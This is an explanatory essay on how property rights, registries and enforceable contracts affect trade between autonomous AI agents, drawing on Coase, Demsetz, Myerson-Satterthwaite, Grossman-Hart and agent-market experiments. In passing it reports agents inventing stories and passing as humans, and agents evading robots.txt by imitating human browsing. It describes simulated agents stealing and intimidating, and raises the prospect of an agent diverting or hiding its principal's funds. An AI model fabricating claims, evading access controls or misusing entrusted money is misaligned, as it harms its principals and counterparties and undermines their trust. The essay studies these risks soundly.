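# Property rights and contract enforcement among autonomous AI agents

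## What it means for an AI agent to own, promise and trade

Property rights and contracts allow strangers to trade. A property right settles who may use and sell a thing, and a contract lets one side act now because the other has promised to do something later. Economists and lawyers have long studied how the two affect the cost of dealings between people and between firms. The subject comes up again with AI agents, which are software systems that buy, sell and negotiate for people and companies, increasingly with other agents.

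*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as autonomous systems that perceive, reason and act for human principals, meaning the people or companies they represent. Most current agents consist of a large language model (a program trained to predict the next word in text and then to follow instructions) plus software that lets the model operate a browser, send an email or make a payment. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe an agent as a system that takes a general instruction, forms its own plan and carries it out, entering into transactions along the way, whereas a chatbot only answers. Their example is an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months.

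### Agents that already spend and bargain

OpenAI's Dots are personal assistants inside ChatGPT. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). They compete with Meta's Muse and an assistant from the startup Instinct. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and it keeps working between conversations. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI gives the example of a Dot that notices a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

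OpenAI's Dots pay with ChatGPT Wallet, which *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) presents as the first wallet that lets agents pay without access to the user's card details. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user is shown the items, the total and the card, and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a token, a substitute for the card with its own number and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card. Users still had to approve every purchase when the wallet reached the $20 plan in the United States in December (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Some sellers refuse purchases by agents: United Airlines has announced that it will block them from booking tickets,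 and Amazon stops them from buying on its platform.

Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, has wider authority. It manages Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that is part of an experiment by Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. Komando.com's *World's first AI store manager* (2026) reports that Luna started with $100,000 and used it to take on a lease, negotiate with suppliers and hire staff. But its authority has limits. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports that when one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts, Luna sent repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the decision and carried it out.

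Anthropic has also tested markets with agents on both sides. In *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent onto a trading floor to pitch and haggle with the other agents. In an earlier experiment, *Project Deal* (2026), agents for 69 employees, each with $100 to spend, made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and nobody could step in once the market had opened. These were small trials among volunteers from one company, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that dealings between agents could outnumber those that involve people before anyone understands how to make them go well.

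### What an exchange costs besides the price

In 1937 the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist. If prices steer labour and materials to wherever they are worth most, an entrepreneur could buy each task on the market as the need arose, and nobody would have a boss. Coase's answer, which Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, compress into a sentence, was that using the price mechanism is itself costly. Someone has to find out what the prices are and negotiate a separate agreement for every job. An employment contract replaces many such agreements with one, in which the worker accepts the employer's direction within certain limits. On this account a firm grows until it costs as much to organise one more task inside the firm as to buy it outside. Later economists called the costs of using the market transaction costs, and the term now covers any cost of making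 an exchange beyond the price. (Coase returned to these costs in 1960 to ask what difference it makes who owns what at the outset.)

Anthropic ran several versions of the Project Deal market in parallel, and in two of them the same seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer. It sold for $65 when the seller's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model, and for $38 when the agent ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If the agents kept within their principals' limits, the bicycle was worth at least $65 to the buyer and at most $38 to the seller, so the trade created at least $27 of value. The price divides that value between buyer and seller, but transaction costs reduce the total. The exchange is worthwhile only if v − c > T, where v is what the item is worth to the buyer, c is what it is worth to the seller, and T is everything the two spend on making the deal.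 Two people who value their time at $20 an hour would use up $27 in about forty minutes each of advertising, messaging and haggling. The median item in the experiment cost $12, and at that price very little trouble may be enough to make a sale pointless.

The costs that make up T fall into five types. Search is the cost of finding a partner. Agents can lower it, since a Dot with a budget and a list of requirements can watch apartment listings all day. Checking is the cost of finding out whether the thing on offer is as described. Agents help less with this, because the buyer's agent cannot look at the bicycle and must rely on what the seller's agent writes. Agents also make things up. While arranging a day out with an employee's dog, one agent in Project Deal made up a harmless story about moving house, but a similar invention about a bicycle's brakes would do harm.

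Bargaining means settling price and terms. The agents in Project Deal did it in ordinary language with no fixed protocol, and their principals only had to sit for an interview of less than ten minutes. Monitoring means watching whether the other side does what it promised, and enforcement means getting the promised thing, or compensation, when it does not. The television refund involves both. A price-match policy is a promise, but a customer may never claim the refund because doing so is too much bother. An agent that spots the price drop and prepares the claim makes the promise worth more.

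Using an agent also adds monitoring work, because the principal has to watch the agent as well as the other side. In Project Deal, sellers with the stronger model got $2.68 more on average for the same item, and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. The participants did not notice the difference, and rated the fairness of deals by the stronger model 4.05 and deals by the weaker one 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides.

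Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to greatly reduce transaction costs, chiefly those of search, communication and contracting. They also expect new frictions, such as congestion and prices that sellers make harder to compare, and they leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. Hadfield and Koh cite a theoretical model by the economist Annie Liang that gives some reason for caution about search. In the model, AI "clones" look for a match among an unlimited number of other clones, but each clone represents its person with small errors. When enough traits matter to the match, people do better by meeting just two others in person than by searching through their clones.

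### Property, promises and three ways to hold money

A property right is a recognised power to use a thing, exclude others from it and transfer it. A thief can use a bicycle and sell it, but lacks this recognition, so other people need not respect the sale. A contract is an agreement that contains promises. It is enforceable when someone or something, such as a court, card company, employer or program, will carry it out or penalise a breach without relying on the parties' goodwill. In Project Deal, Anthropic enforced payment by giving each participant a gift card afterwards for $100, plus the value of what they had sold and minus the value of what they had bought, so no buyer could refuse to pay. Delivery relied on colleagues turning up with their goods.

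An agent can have three different relationships to the money it spends. In the simplest, it handles its principal's property, as with ChatGPT Wallet. The user owns the card and the goods and authorises each purchase, and every approval leaves a record of what the user allowed. If the goods are defective, the user can raise a dispute under the card's protections.

In another arrangement, the agent can spend someone else's money without asking, up to a fixed budget. Luna is one example. Another is Mona, an agent at a café in Stockholm. Andon Labs signed the café's lease, then gave Mona a budget and full authority over operations, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). OpenAI expects users of its wallet to move toward this arrangement, setting limits by amount, category or period instead of approving each purchase.

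A budget that an agent holds for its user can look much like ownership. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two assistants that want the same holiday accommodation for their respective users. One gives way, and the other pays it for the concession in a currency made for agents. The agent that gave way can then spend this balance to get its way in another negotiation. The balance is still a budget, because the agent spends it on requests that matter more to its user.

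An agent that owned something in its own name would have the power to use it, exclude others from it and transfer it, and everyone else, including the agent's creator, would have to respect those powers. No agent is in that position today, since courts do not recognise an AI system as an owner. Two episodes could be mistaken for ownership. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Willison's post about the experiment, also titled *Project Vend*, quotes the model's instructions, which began "You are the owner of a vending machine" and warned of bankruptcy if the balance fell below zero. Those words may have affected the model's behaviour, but they did not make it the legal owner of anything. In Project Deal, an employee told her agent that it could buy one thing for under $5 as a gift to itself. It chose 19 ping-pong balls,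 which Anthropic now keeps in the office "on behalf of Claude". Claude cannot stop anyone from taking them, no court would order their return to Claude, and Anthropic could throw them out at any time.

### Whose agent, and aligned with whom

An agent has a creator, a principal and a user, though one party may fill more than one of these roles. The creator built the agent and, under present law, owns it. The principal is the party it acts for, and the user is whoever gives it instructions. OpenAI is the creator of a Dot, and the subscriber is both principal and user. When an office worker orders paper through a company's purchasing agent, the worker is the user and the company is the principal. The roles are harder to assign for Luna, because Anthropic made the underlying model, while Andon Labs set up the shop Luna runs and is also Luna's principal.

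Hadfield and Koh use "principal" to mean the designer of an AI system, whereas Shahidi and colleagues use it to mean the human whom the agent serves. The second usage is more helpful for discussing trade, because the designer and the human can want different things. For example, OpenAI currently takes no cut of purchases through its wallet, but if it began to, it would earn money from purchases that some users would be better off without.

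For the same reason, "aligned" is incomplete until one says with whom. An aligned agent pursues what those it serves want, whether they are its creator, its principal or people in general. In the folding bicycle sale, a seller's agent aligned with its principal holds out for $65, while a buyer's agent aligned with its own principal presses for $38. An agent aligned with people in general would have little reason to prefer either price, since the combined gain is at least $27 at both, but it would care that the sale goes through and that the buyer hears about the faults. An agent aligned with its creator might favour whatever closes the most deals or avoids bad publicity for the company. So two agents can both be perfectly aligned with their principals and still have cause to haggle, bluff and hold each other to terms.

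Anthropic has run into this problem in practice. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that, before sending its agents into such negotiations, the company has been consulting law firms on how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side. Lawyers have to be loyal to their client while showing some regard for everyone else, and they have long had rules for this.

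Alignment of any of these kinds is hard to achieve, and Hadfield and Koh explain why by comparing it to writing contracts. A designer cannot specify a reward that captures everything they want from a system, just as two parties cannot write a contract that provides for every possible circumstance. The agent may then optimise well for something slightly different from what the designer wanted. An agent is partly misaligned when some of its goals differ from those of the people it serves.

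An agent can also fail its principal because it doesn't know what the principal wants. In Project Swap, each participant ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with their principals' on 61% of pairs, while random guessing would have matched on 50%. Anthropic attributed most of the market's shortfall to the agents' limited knowledge of people's tastes, and little of it to how they traded. In Project Deal, one agent that was trying to serve its principal bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

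### Agents with no claim to what their creators own

Do clear ownership and enforceable contracts make trade between agents cheaper, and if so, how? Which of those benefits would remain if the agents were aligned and had no claim to what their creators own?

"No claim" can mean that the agent has no legal entitlement, so no court would award it any of its creator's assets or the proceeds of its own work. It can also mean that the agent does not want such things. Suppose a shopkeeping agent has no legal entitlement to the $100,000 it holds but wants money of its own. If it fails to pay a supplier, the supplier cannot collect from the agent and must pursue the company behind it. The agent also has a reason to divert the company's funds or hide how it spends them. Now suppose the law lets the agent own the $100,000, but the agent does not care whether it keeps the money. The supplier can collect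 from the agent, but the threat of losing the money will do little to make the agent keep its promises.

The wish needs to be defined narrowly, as a wish to have things for one's own sake. An agent without that wish can still want money for its task. A shopkeeping agent, for example, needs cash to restock the shelves, so a fine that takes all its cash would matter to it. Neither reading of "no claim" concerns the principal's property. A Dot has no entitlement to any of OpenAI's assets, but it can still spend its user's money.

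No agent now in use has the entitlement. There is little evidence on whether agents also lack the wish. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models choose as if they had consistent preferences, as well as researchers who dispute whether those preferences are stable. They caution that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next. The ping-pong balls are weak evidence of a wish, because the agent wrote that they were just the sort of thing it would want only after its principal had invited it to buy itself a present. Another agent in the same market wrote about its new home, and Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human online.

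## How clear ownership lowers the cost of a deal

When ownership is clear, the parties to a deal do not have to work out, or fight over, who is entitled to sell. The economic argument for this began with *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960), which uses the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto the farm next door and eat the crops. Coase argued that the harm runs both ways, since protecting the crops means producing less meat, whereas most economists of the day would have made the rancher pay damages or a tax. Total output depends on which loss is larger, and the neighbours can settle that themselves if they can bargain.

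In Coase's example, a third steer destroys another $3 of crops a year. If the law makes the rancher liable, the rancher keeps a third steer only when it earns more than $3 on top of its other costs. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer will pay up to $3 a year to keep the herd at two, and a rancher who keeps the third steer gives up that payment. The third steer costs the rancher $3 under both rules, so the herd is the same size, and the rule decides only which neighbour pays the other. But there has to be a rule, because without an "initial delimitation of rights", Coase wrote, the market has nothing to transfer. A farmer who doesn't know whether the rancher is liable doesn't know whether to demand compensation or offer to pay for a smaller herd.

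Suppose a night of computing time on a cluster of processors is worth 40 to agent A's principal and 70 to agent B's. If A's principal owns the time, the agents can agree on any price between 40 and 70, and the sale creates 30 of value. If B's principal owns it, A can offer at most 40, so B's principal keeps it. B's principal ends up with the computing time in both cases, but initial ownership affects how much each principal gains. At a price of 55, A's principal is 55 better off, and B's principal 55 worse off, than if B's principal had owned the time from the start.

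### What the argument assumes

The economist George Stigler named this result the Coase theorem in 1966. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, found dozens of versions, many inconsistent with one another, and offered one that holds as a matter of logic. If the parties are rational and transacting costs nothing, resources go to efficient uses however the law first distributes the rights. Medema adds two conditions for the stronger claim that resources go to the same uses whatever the initial distribution. Wealth must not change how much anyone wants the asset, and a lack of cash must not stop anyone from bidding what the asset is worth to them.

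That last condition fails easily for agents on a budget. If B's principal values the block at 70 but limits B's spending to 35, whichever principal owns the block at the start will keep it.

To assume that transacting costs nothing is also to assume that the buyer knows what is on offer, that nobody doubts who owns it, and that each side can count on the other to perform, which is what contracts are for. Coase never thought this described the real world, and Medema calls the costless case "a convenient fiction" that Coase used against other economists' equally fictional models. About two-thirds of the 1960 article deals with what happens when coordination is costly.

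Suppose the cost of checking A's title to the block and the expected cost of later disputes total 35 for the two sides. The gain from trade is 30, so they don't trade, and the block stays with A's principal, who gets 40 from it, although B's principal would get 70. A reliable registry of who holds which block cuts the cost to 5, so the trade goes ahead and leaves a net gain of 25. This is less than the 30 reduction in cost because, without the registry, the principals avoided the 35 by not trading. Without the registry, initial ownership also affects output, since the block reaches its best use only if B's principal owned it from the start.

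### Which costs faster agents remove by themselves

Fast enough agents could make deals easier and better without any change in who owns what, which might seem to make the registry unnecessary. Shahidi and colleagues expect search to take little effort because an agent can request and compare many quotes at once. They also expect bargaining to be easier because delays no longer take up people's time. Their example is an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027, and it could run many such negotiations in parallel. Agents may also choose better contracts than their principals would. Many people pick a phone plan that doesn't suit their usage, and firms earn money from the mistake.

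Speed would even help with part of the 35, because an agent can read records of title, where they exist, for almost nothing. But a data centre may have promised the same night to two customers. An agent that reads both contracts in a second can't tell which customer would win in court, so B's principal would take on a lawsuit along with the computing time. Only a rule about whose claim prevails can lower that cost.

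A related problem arises when nobody has the power to exclude others. *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (Demsetz, 1967) describes land that everyone in a community may use. A farmer asks an engineer to stop building a dam nearby. The engineer will stop for a payment, but can't promise that another engineer won't take up the work, since anyone may build there. The farmer has to bargain with the whole community instead of one neighbour. Fast agents could conduct all those negotiations at a real saving, but they couldn't guarantee that nobody else would build, and each payment would give the next engineer a reason to turn up. A private owner can sell that guarantee because they can keep other people off the land.

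Agents cannot make up for missing property rights by learning. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) models two players who choose repeatedly without knowing their payoffs in advance. The first player's choices affect the second player's payoff, as when two agents share a server and one runs jobs that slow the other down. The loss is the gap between the best total payoff the pair could have had over T rounds and the total they got. Suppose the first player has one action that is best for itself but not for the pair. The better it learns, the more reliably it takes that action. Without property rights, the loss therefore grows in proportion to T, however well the second player adapts.

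In this model, property rights let the second player offer the first a payment for taking a particular action. If the second player uses a suitable strategy to choose these payments, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the payment arrives whenever the first player does as asked, so the result depends on enforcement as well as on rights. The theorem is also about simple learning rules, and language models may behave differently. Real bargaining can fail to reach the efficient outcome even when rights are clear. Scheid and colleagues cite a study of Danish waterworks that could pay farmers, who held the rights, to pollute less. The outcome was still inefficient, and the study attributed this to transaction costs, imperfect information and people who did not maximise their gains.

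Hadfield and Koh make the more basic point that voluntary trade presumes property, contract and agency law. Before B pays for the block, property law has to settle who may sell it, and agency law, the rules on when a representative's acts bind the person represented, has to settle whether A may sell it for the owner. Contract law decides what B's principal can claim if the cluster fails at midnight. Applying these laws requires knowing who the parties are. In ancient Athens only registered citizens could own land or go to court over a contract, and firms today must register before they can sue. AI agents have no comparable system. A registry entry for "agent A" is of little use if A's creator can run a thousand copies of it, so the entry has to lead to someone a court can reach.

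The rules need not all come from a state. Hadfield and Koh also note that merchants kept records of one another's conduct and formed clubs to enforce good behaviour long before the modern regulatory state. A platform could do the same for agents, creating a system of rights that substitutes for courts.

### Costs that agents raise

Agents also create problems. When a tailored application letter takes no effort to write, employers receive far more of them and have more trouble picking the right candidate. Each applicant acts sensibly, but the market as a whole works worse, which Shahidi and colleagues call congestion. They also expect price obfuscation, because sellers have a reason to make their offers harder to compare if agents compare every offer. The history of online shopping supports this worry. Many economists predicted that easy internet search would eliminate price differences, but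 those differences largely persisted.

AI agents could lower or raise the cost of checking identity. Shahidi and colleagues predict that agents will lower it, but they also describe agents that pass for humans and make it harder to spot one person behind many accounts. The cost seems unlikely to fall without new identification systems, which would have costs of their own.

Congestion is partly a problem of missing rights. Websites have traditionally not charged for each visit, so an agent that requests ten thousand pages uses capacity that someone else pays for. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, now offers a "pay-per-crawl" feature that lets site owners charge agents for access. Shahidi and colleagues liken it to a Pigouvian tax, which makes people pay for the costs they impose on others. It fits Coase's account just as well, since a site owner who can turn an agent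 away can also sell it access. Clearer ownership would not prevent obfuscation, such as a shop hiding a delivery fee until the last page, because the shop's ownership of its goods is not in question.

### When neither side knows the other's value

Even with a good registry and fast agents, the sale of the computing block could fail. B knows that the block is worth 70 to its principal, but A doesn't, so B can get a better price by acting as if it were worth 50. A has the same reason to pretend that the block is worth 60 to its own principal instead of 40. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that in a wide class of cases no bargaining procedure can rule out such failures.

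Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one indivisible item. Each side knows its own value for the item and treats the other's as an independent random draw. The possible values fill two overlapping intervals without gaps, so nobody can be sure in advance whether a trade is worthwhile. Both sides are risk-neutral, and money is worth the same to them whatever happens to the item. Either may refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no procedure leads to a trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

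The reason is that a buyer with a high value will reveal it only if this earns at least as much as pretending to have a lower one. A seller with a low value needs a similar reward for revealing it. Together, these rewards exceed the total gains from efficient trade. The smallest outside subsidy that would fill the gap is ∫(1 − F₂(t))F₁(t)dt, integrated from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest. Here F₁(t) is the chance that the seller's value is below t, and 1 − F₂(t) is the chance that the buyer's is above it. If every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely for both, the subsidy is about 16.7, equal to the expected gains from efficient trade.

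Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure in this case produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. A simple game achieves this result. Both sides name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium A asks 51.7 for the block, B bids 55, and they trade at about 53.3. If the block had been worth 50 to A's principal, A would have asked 58.3 and the sale would have failed, wasting a gain of 20 even though title was perfectly clear. Under this procedure 7 out of every 16 worthwhile trades fail, but they are the small ones and account for only about 16% of the possible gains. More haggling would not prevent these losses, because the theorem covers every set of bargaining rules, including those with thousands of rounds.

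Whether private information prevents efficient trade depends on the conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade if the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties can sometimes trade efficiently when a trader's wealth can affect what the item is worth to them. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that private information eliminates at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

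Having many buyers and sellers helps most. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* reviews research finding that trade becomes almost fully efficient as their numbers grow. Computing time is a fairly standard product that many firms sell, so its market could come close to full efficiency. The sale of a dataset with one owner and one interested buyer is much closer to the case in the theorem.

### What it costs to define a right

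Someone has to build the registry and keep its records accurate. If that costs 10,000 and each trade the registry makes possible yields a net gain of 25, it needs 400 such trades to break even. With only a handful of sales a year, the principals would do better to leave the ownership of spare computing time vague.

Demsetz turned this comparison into a theory that people create property rights when the gains exceed the cost of defining and policing them. His main evidence was the fur trade around Quebec. Before European demand for furs grew, Indigenous hunters there took animals mainly for food, overhunting did little harm, and nobody owned hunting land. The demand made each animal more valuable and hunting more intense, and by the early eighteenth century groups were marking out territories by cutting their crests into trees. The rights had limits. A starving hunter could kill and eat another's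 beaver as long as he left the fur and the tail. Similar rights did not develop on the southwestern plains, where the animals had less commercial value and wandered over huge areas.

A right to computing time is easy to define and worth having. The operator of a cluster can lock out anyone without a password, two jobs can't both use all of the same processor at once, and an hour that nobody uses is lost.

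Data can be copied without loss, so A can sell B a dataset while A's principal keeps the original. If the dataset is worth 40 to A's principal and 70 to B's, the copy creates 70 in value rather than 30. Even if unclear title costs 35, the sale still yields a gain of 35. Unclear ownership is therefore less likely to block this trade than a sale of computing time. The gain is smaller if the dataset is valuable to A's principal because nobody else has it. In the extreme case, the copy destroys all 40 of that value and the gain falls to 30.

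Clear ownership of goods like data has a drawback that clear ownership of computing time doesn't. If A's principal charges 60 for each copy, a third user who values the data at 10 goes without it, although another copy would cost nobody anything. But if anyone could copy the data freely, there might be little reason to collect it. Demsetz made the same argument for copyright and patents, saying that people will put less effort into new ideas if everyone else can take them at once. Rights over data should probably be weaker than rights over processors, though how much weaker depends on what the data cost to produce.

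Access to data is also hard to control. Some platforms try to keep agents out with lawsuits, terms of service and robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. Agents can get around these measures by imitating human browsing or by running on the user's own device. Shahidi and colleagues warn that platforms that receive nothing for their data may stop investing in its quality, while platforms that can shut out every outside agent may use that power against competitors.

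Most of this also applies to model outputs. A report that one agent writes for another costs almost nothing to copy, and a buyer who has read it to check its quality no longer needs to pay for it. The law also may not recognise anyone as the owner of what an agent produces.

### What has been measured

No published experiment seems to have compared what it costs AI agents to trade the same goods when ownership is clear and when it is unclear. In Anthropic's Project Deal and Project Swap, nobody had reason to doubt that participants owned what they offered. Most other simulated markets are too simple to test this. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes economic simulations with language-model agents as small and constrained, often with two agents and a fixed way of interacting. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) finds that earlier work lacks the feedback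 and enforcement of real marketplaces.

The closest evidence comes from a simulated town. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) put ten agents, all running on the same Grok model, in a town where they could work for credits, talk, vote and recharge their energy, but also steal credits, punch, intimidate and burn down buildings. One experiment ran each set of rules five times, for three simulated days per run. With no enforcement, the agents committed 191 crimes. When victims and witnesses could report a crime and have the offender sanctioned, the agents committed 267 or 260, depending on the kind of proof required. When software blocked every criminal act before it took effect, there were no crimes.

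One agent, Anchor, committed 90% of the crimes and had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", so the results don't show that punishment encourages theft. Excluding Anchor's crimes, the total was 39 with no enforcement and 18 and 9 with sanctions. That is some sign that sanctions restrained the other agents, but the numbers are small, and victims reported few of the crimes. In an earlier round, almost all the crimes were intimidation rather than theft. Two of the researchers also designed the blocking protocol, although they registered their plans in advance and published all their runs.

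When the software signed and recorded every action but did nothing with the record, crime stayed about as high as in the town with no record. A clear record of who took what does not create a property right if nobody has to give anything back. In another experiment, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which kept the record and cheated. It let through 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld all 55 of its false accusations. When every organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. The example of the computing block assumed a reliable registry, but a registry run by one of the traders may not be reliable.

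The town does not show how much harder unclear ownership makes a deal. Ownership of credits there was never in doubt, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues counted crimes, survivors, votes and work shifts, but not trades. A fairly easy direct test would be to run several copies of a market like Project Deal side by side. In each copy, two sellers would both claim to own some of the listed items, and only half of the markets would have a registry. The number of completed sales, and the messages and checks each one took, would give a first estimate of how much of the 35 a registry removes and how much the agents could have saved without one.

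## How enforceable contracts make promises credible

A registry can show that a night of computing time belongs to agent A's principal, but it can't make A hand over a night it has promised. Suppose two agents agree to swap nights on their principals' clusters. Each principal values a night on its own cluster at 1 and a night on the other's, which suits its work better, at 2. Each agent has to decide whether to release its night before seeing whether the other has. If both deliver, each principal gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one delivers, the principal of the agent that withheld has both nights, worth 3, and the other principal has nothing.

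Whatever B does, A's principal is better off by 1 if A withholds, and the same is true for B. Two agents that each serve their own principal well therefore end up with 1 apiece when they could have had 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same payoffs in its comparison of ways to get language models to cooperate.

### A payment that changes the best choice

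*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds a binding contract to the same game. (Its payoffs are all lower by 3, which doesn't affect the agents' choices.) Under the contract, an agent that withholds pays the other agent 1.5. If both withhold, the payments cancel.

| Outcome | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both deliver | A 2, B 2 | A 2, B 2 |
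| Only A delivers | A 0, B 3 | A 1.5, B 1.5 |
| Only B delivers | A 3, B 0 | A 1.5, B 1.5 |
| Neither delivers | A 1, B 1 | A 1, B 1 |

A now does better by delivering, whether or not B does. It gets 2 instead of 1.5 if B delivers, and 1.5 instead of 1 if B doesn't. Both agents have reason to sign, since refusing leaves each principal with 1 and signing brings each 2. If the contract works, both agents deliver and neither pays the 1.5 owed for not delivering.

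To find how large the payment must be in general, write R for what each side gets when both deliver and P for what each gets when neither does. T is what an agent gets by withholding from a partner that delivers, and S is what that partner gets. A transfer t from the agent that withholds to the agent that delivers makes delivering the better choice in every case if

t > T − R and t > P − S.

When t > T − R, an agent gains nothing by cheating a partner that delivers, and when t > P − S, it can safely deliver to a partner that might not. Both differences are 1 in the example, so t = 1.5 meets both conditions. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives a similar game in which a transfer of exactly 1 makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its choice alone. But the players are indifferent at that amount,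 and mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

A transfer can meet one condition but not the other. Suppose a principal left without any computing time also misses a deadline, so that S is −2. A transfer of 1.5 still removes the gain from cheating, but an agent that expects the other to withhold will also withhold, because delivering alone would leave its principal with −0.5 instead of 1. The transfer also has to be larger when enforcement is unreliable. If the payment goes through with probability p, p × t has to exceed both differences, so in the original game a transfer of 1.5 works only when p is above two-thirds.

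Binding payments matter because a selfish player has no reason to pay once the other has acted. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that, for this reason, letting players reward each other voluntarily cannot change the equilibria of a game. They also prove a more general result about contracts, for games with any number of players and many steps. If everyone can see the whole state of the game, and contracts can attach large enough payments to whatever happens in it, every equilibrium without empty threats has the highest possible total payoff. The agent that proposes the contract keeps the whole gain, because it can offer the others terms that leave them no better off. Players cannot breach a contract in this model because the transfers change their rewards directly. The theorem therefore shows the value of perfect enforcement but assumes that someone provides it.

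An agent aligned with people in general would deliver its night without enforcement, because delivery always raises the two principals' total by 1. But Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) argue in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* that principals have good reason not to want such an agent. An agent with access to someone's bank account shouldn't give money away without permission, and a negotiating agent shouldn't split the difference when a better deal is possible.

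### The dataset that nobody makes

In the swap, both agents act at once, but in other deals one side often has to spend money long before the other pays. Suppose a dataset costs its seller 50 to make and is worth 80 to one buyer and nothing to anyone else. Making it would create 30 of value.

Suppose a dataset would cost one agent 50 to make and is worth 80 to another. If they leave the price open until the dataset exists, the seller will have already spent the 50 and can't recover it by walking away. Equally strong bargainers will then split the 80, so the seller gets 40 and loses 10. A seller who expects this won't make the dataset, and the two lose a joint gain of 30. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The buyer might promise in advance to pay 65, but without enforcement the buyer can still offer 40 once the dataset exists, and a seller with no other customer will take it. If the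 price of 65 is enforceable, the seller makes the dataset and each side gains 15. Any enforceable price between 50 and 80 would get it made.

The problem depends on the even split and on the lack of other buyers. A seller who could count on getting 50 of the 80 would break even. A second buyer who valued the data at 70 would push the price to at least 70. Hold-up is therefore mainly a danger for things made to order, rather than for standard goods like ordinary computing time. Paying in advance doesn't solve the problem, because the buyer then has to trust the seller. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who pays a contractor for a house that won't be ready for over a year.

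### When the contract is silent

The price of 65 works only if the contract says clearly enough what the seller must deliver. Most contracts leave something out. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) describe a publisher who orders a certain number of copies of a book from a printer. If the book turns out to deserve another print run that the contract doesn't mention, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print it. Grossman and Hart define ownership by this residual control right, the power to decide whatever the contract leaves open about an asset.

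Who owns the press affects how much the publisher and printer invest in their relationship, even when every later negotiation goes perfectly. Grossman and Hart assume that negotiating over the new run costs nothing and always reaches the efficient result, so the two firms will agree to the run if it is worth more than it costs. But an owner who can refuse gets a bigger share of the gain. Before the book comes out, each firm's manager decides how much effort to put into the relationship, knowing what share to expect, and a manager who expects a small share puts in less.

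AI agents that renegotiate in seconds at no cost would still face hold-up, because their bargaining would be close to what Grossman and Hart already assume. The seller of the dataset loses 10 because of how the two sides divide the 80, no matter how quickly they divide it.

If the publisher buys the printing firm, the printer's manager loses the power to refuse and has less reason to invest. The publisher cannot promise to interfere only when that is useful, because residual rights are by definition the ones that nobody could list in advance. On this theory, one firm should buy another when the purchase would improve its own management's work more than it would harm the other's.

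*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) treats residual control as only the power to exclude others from an asset. In its example, a chef on a luxury yacht can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one tycoon and useful only on board. Nobody can write a contract about it beforehand. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon, and a three-way split gives the chef 80, which is less than the chef spent. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable, so the chef bargains with the tycoon alone and gets 120. The chef therefore learns the cuisine only if the tycoon owns the yacht.

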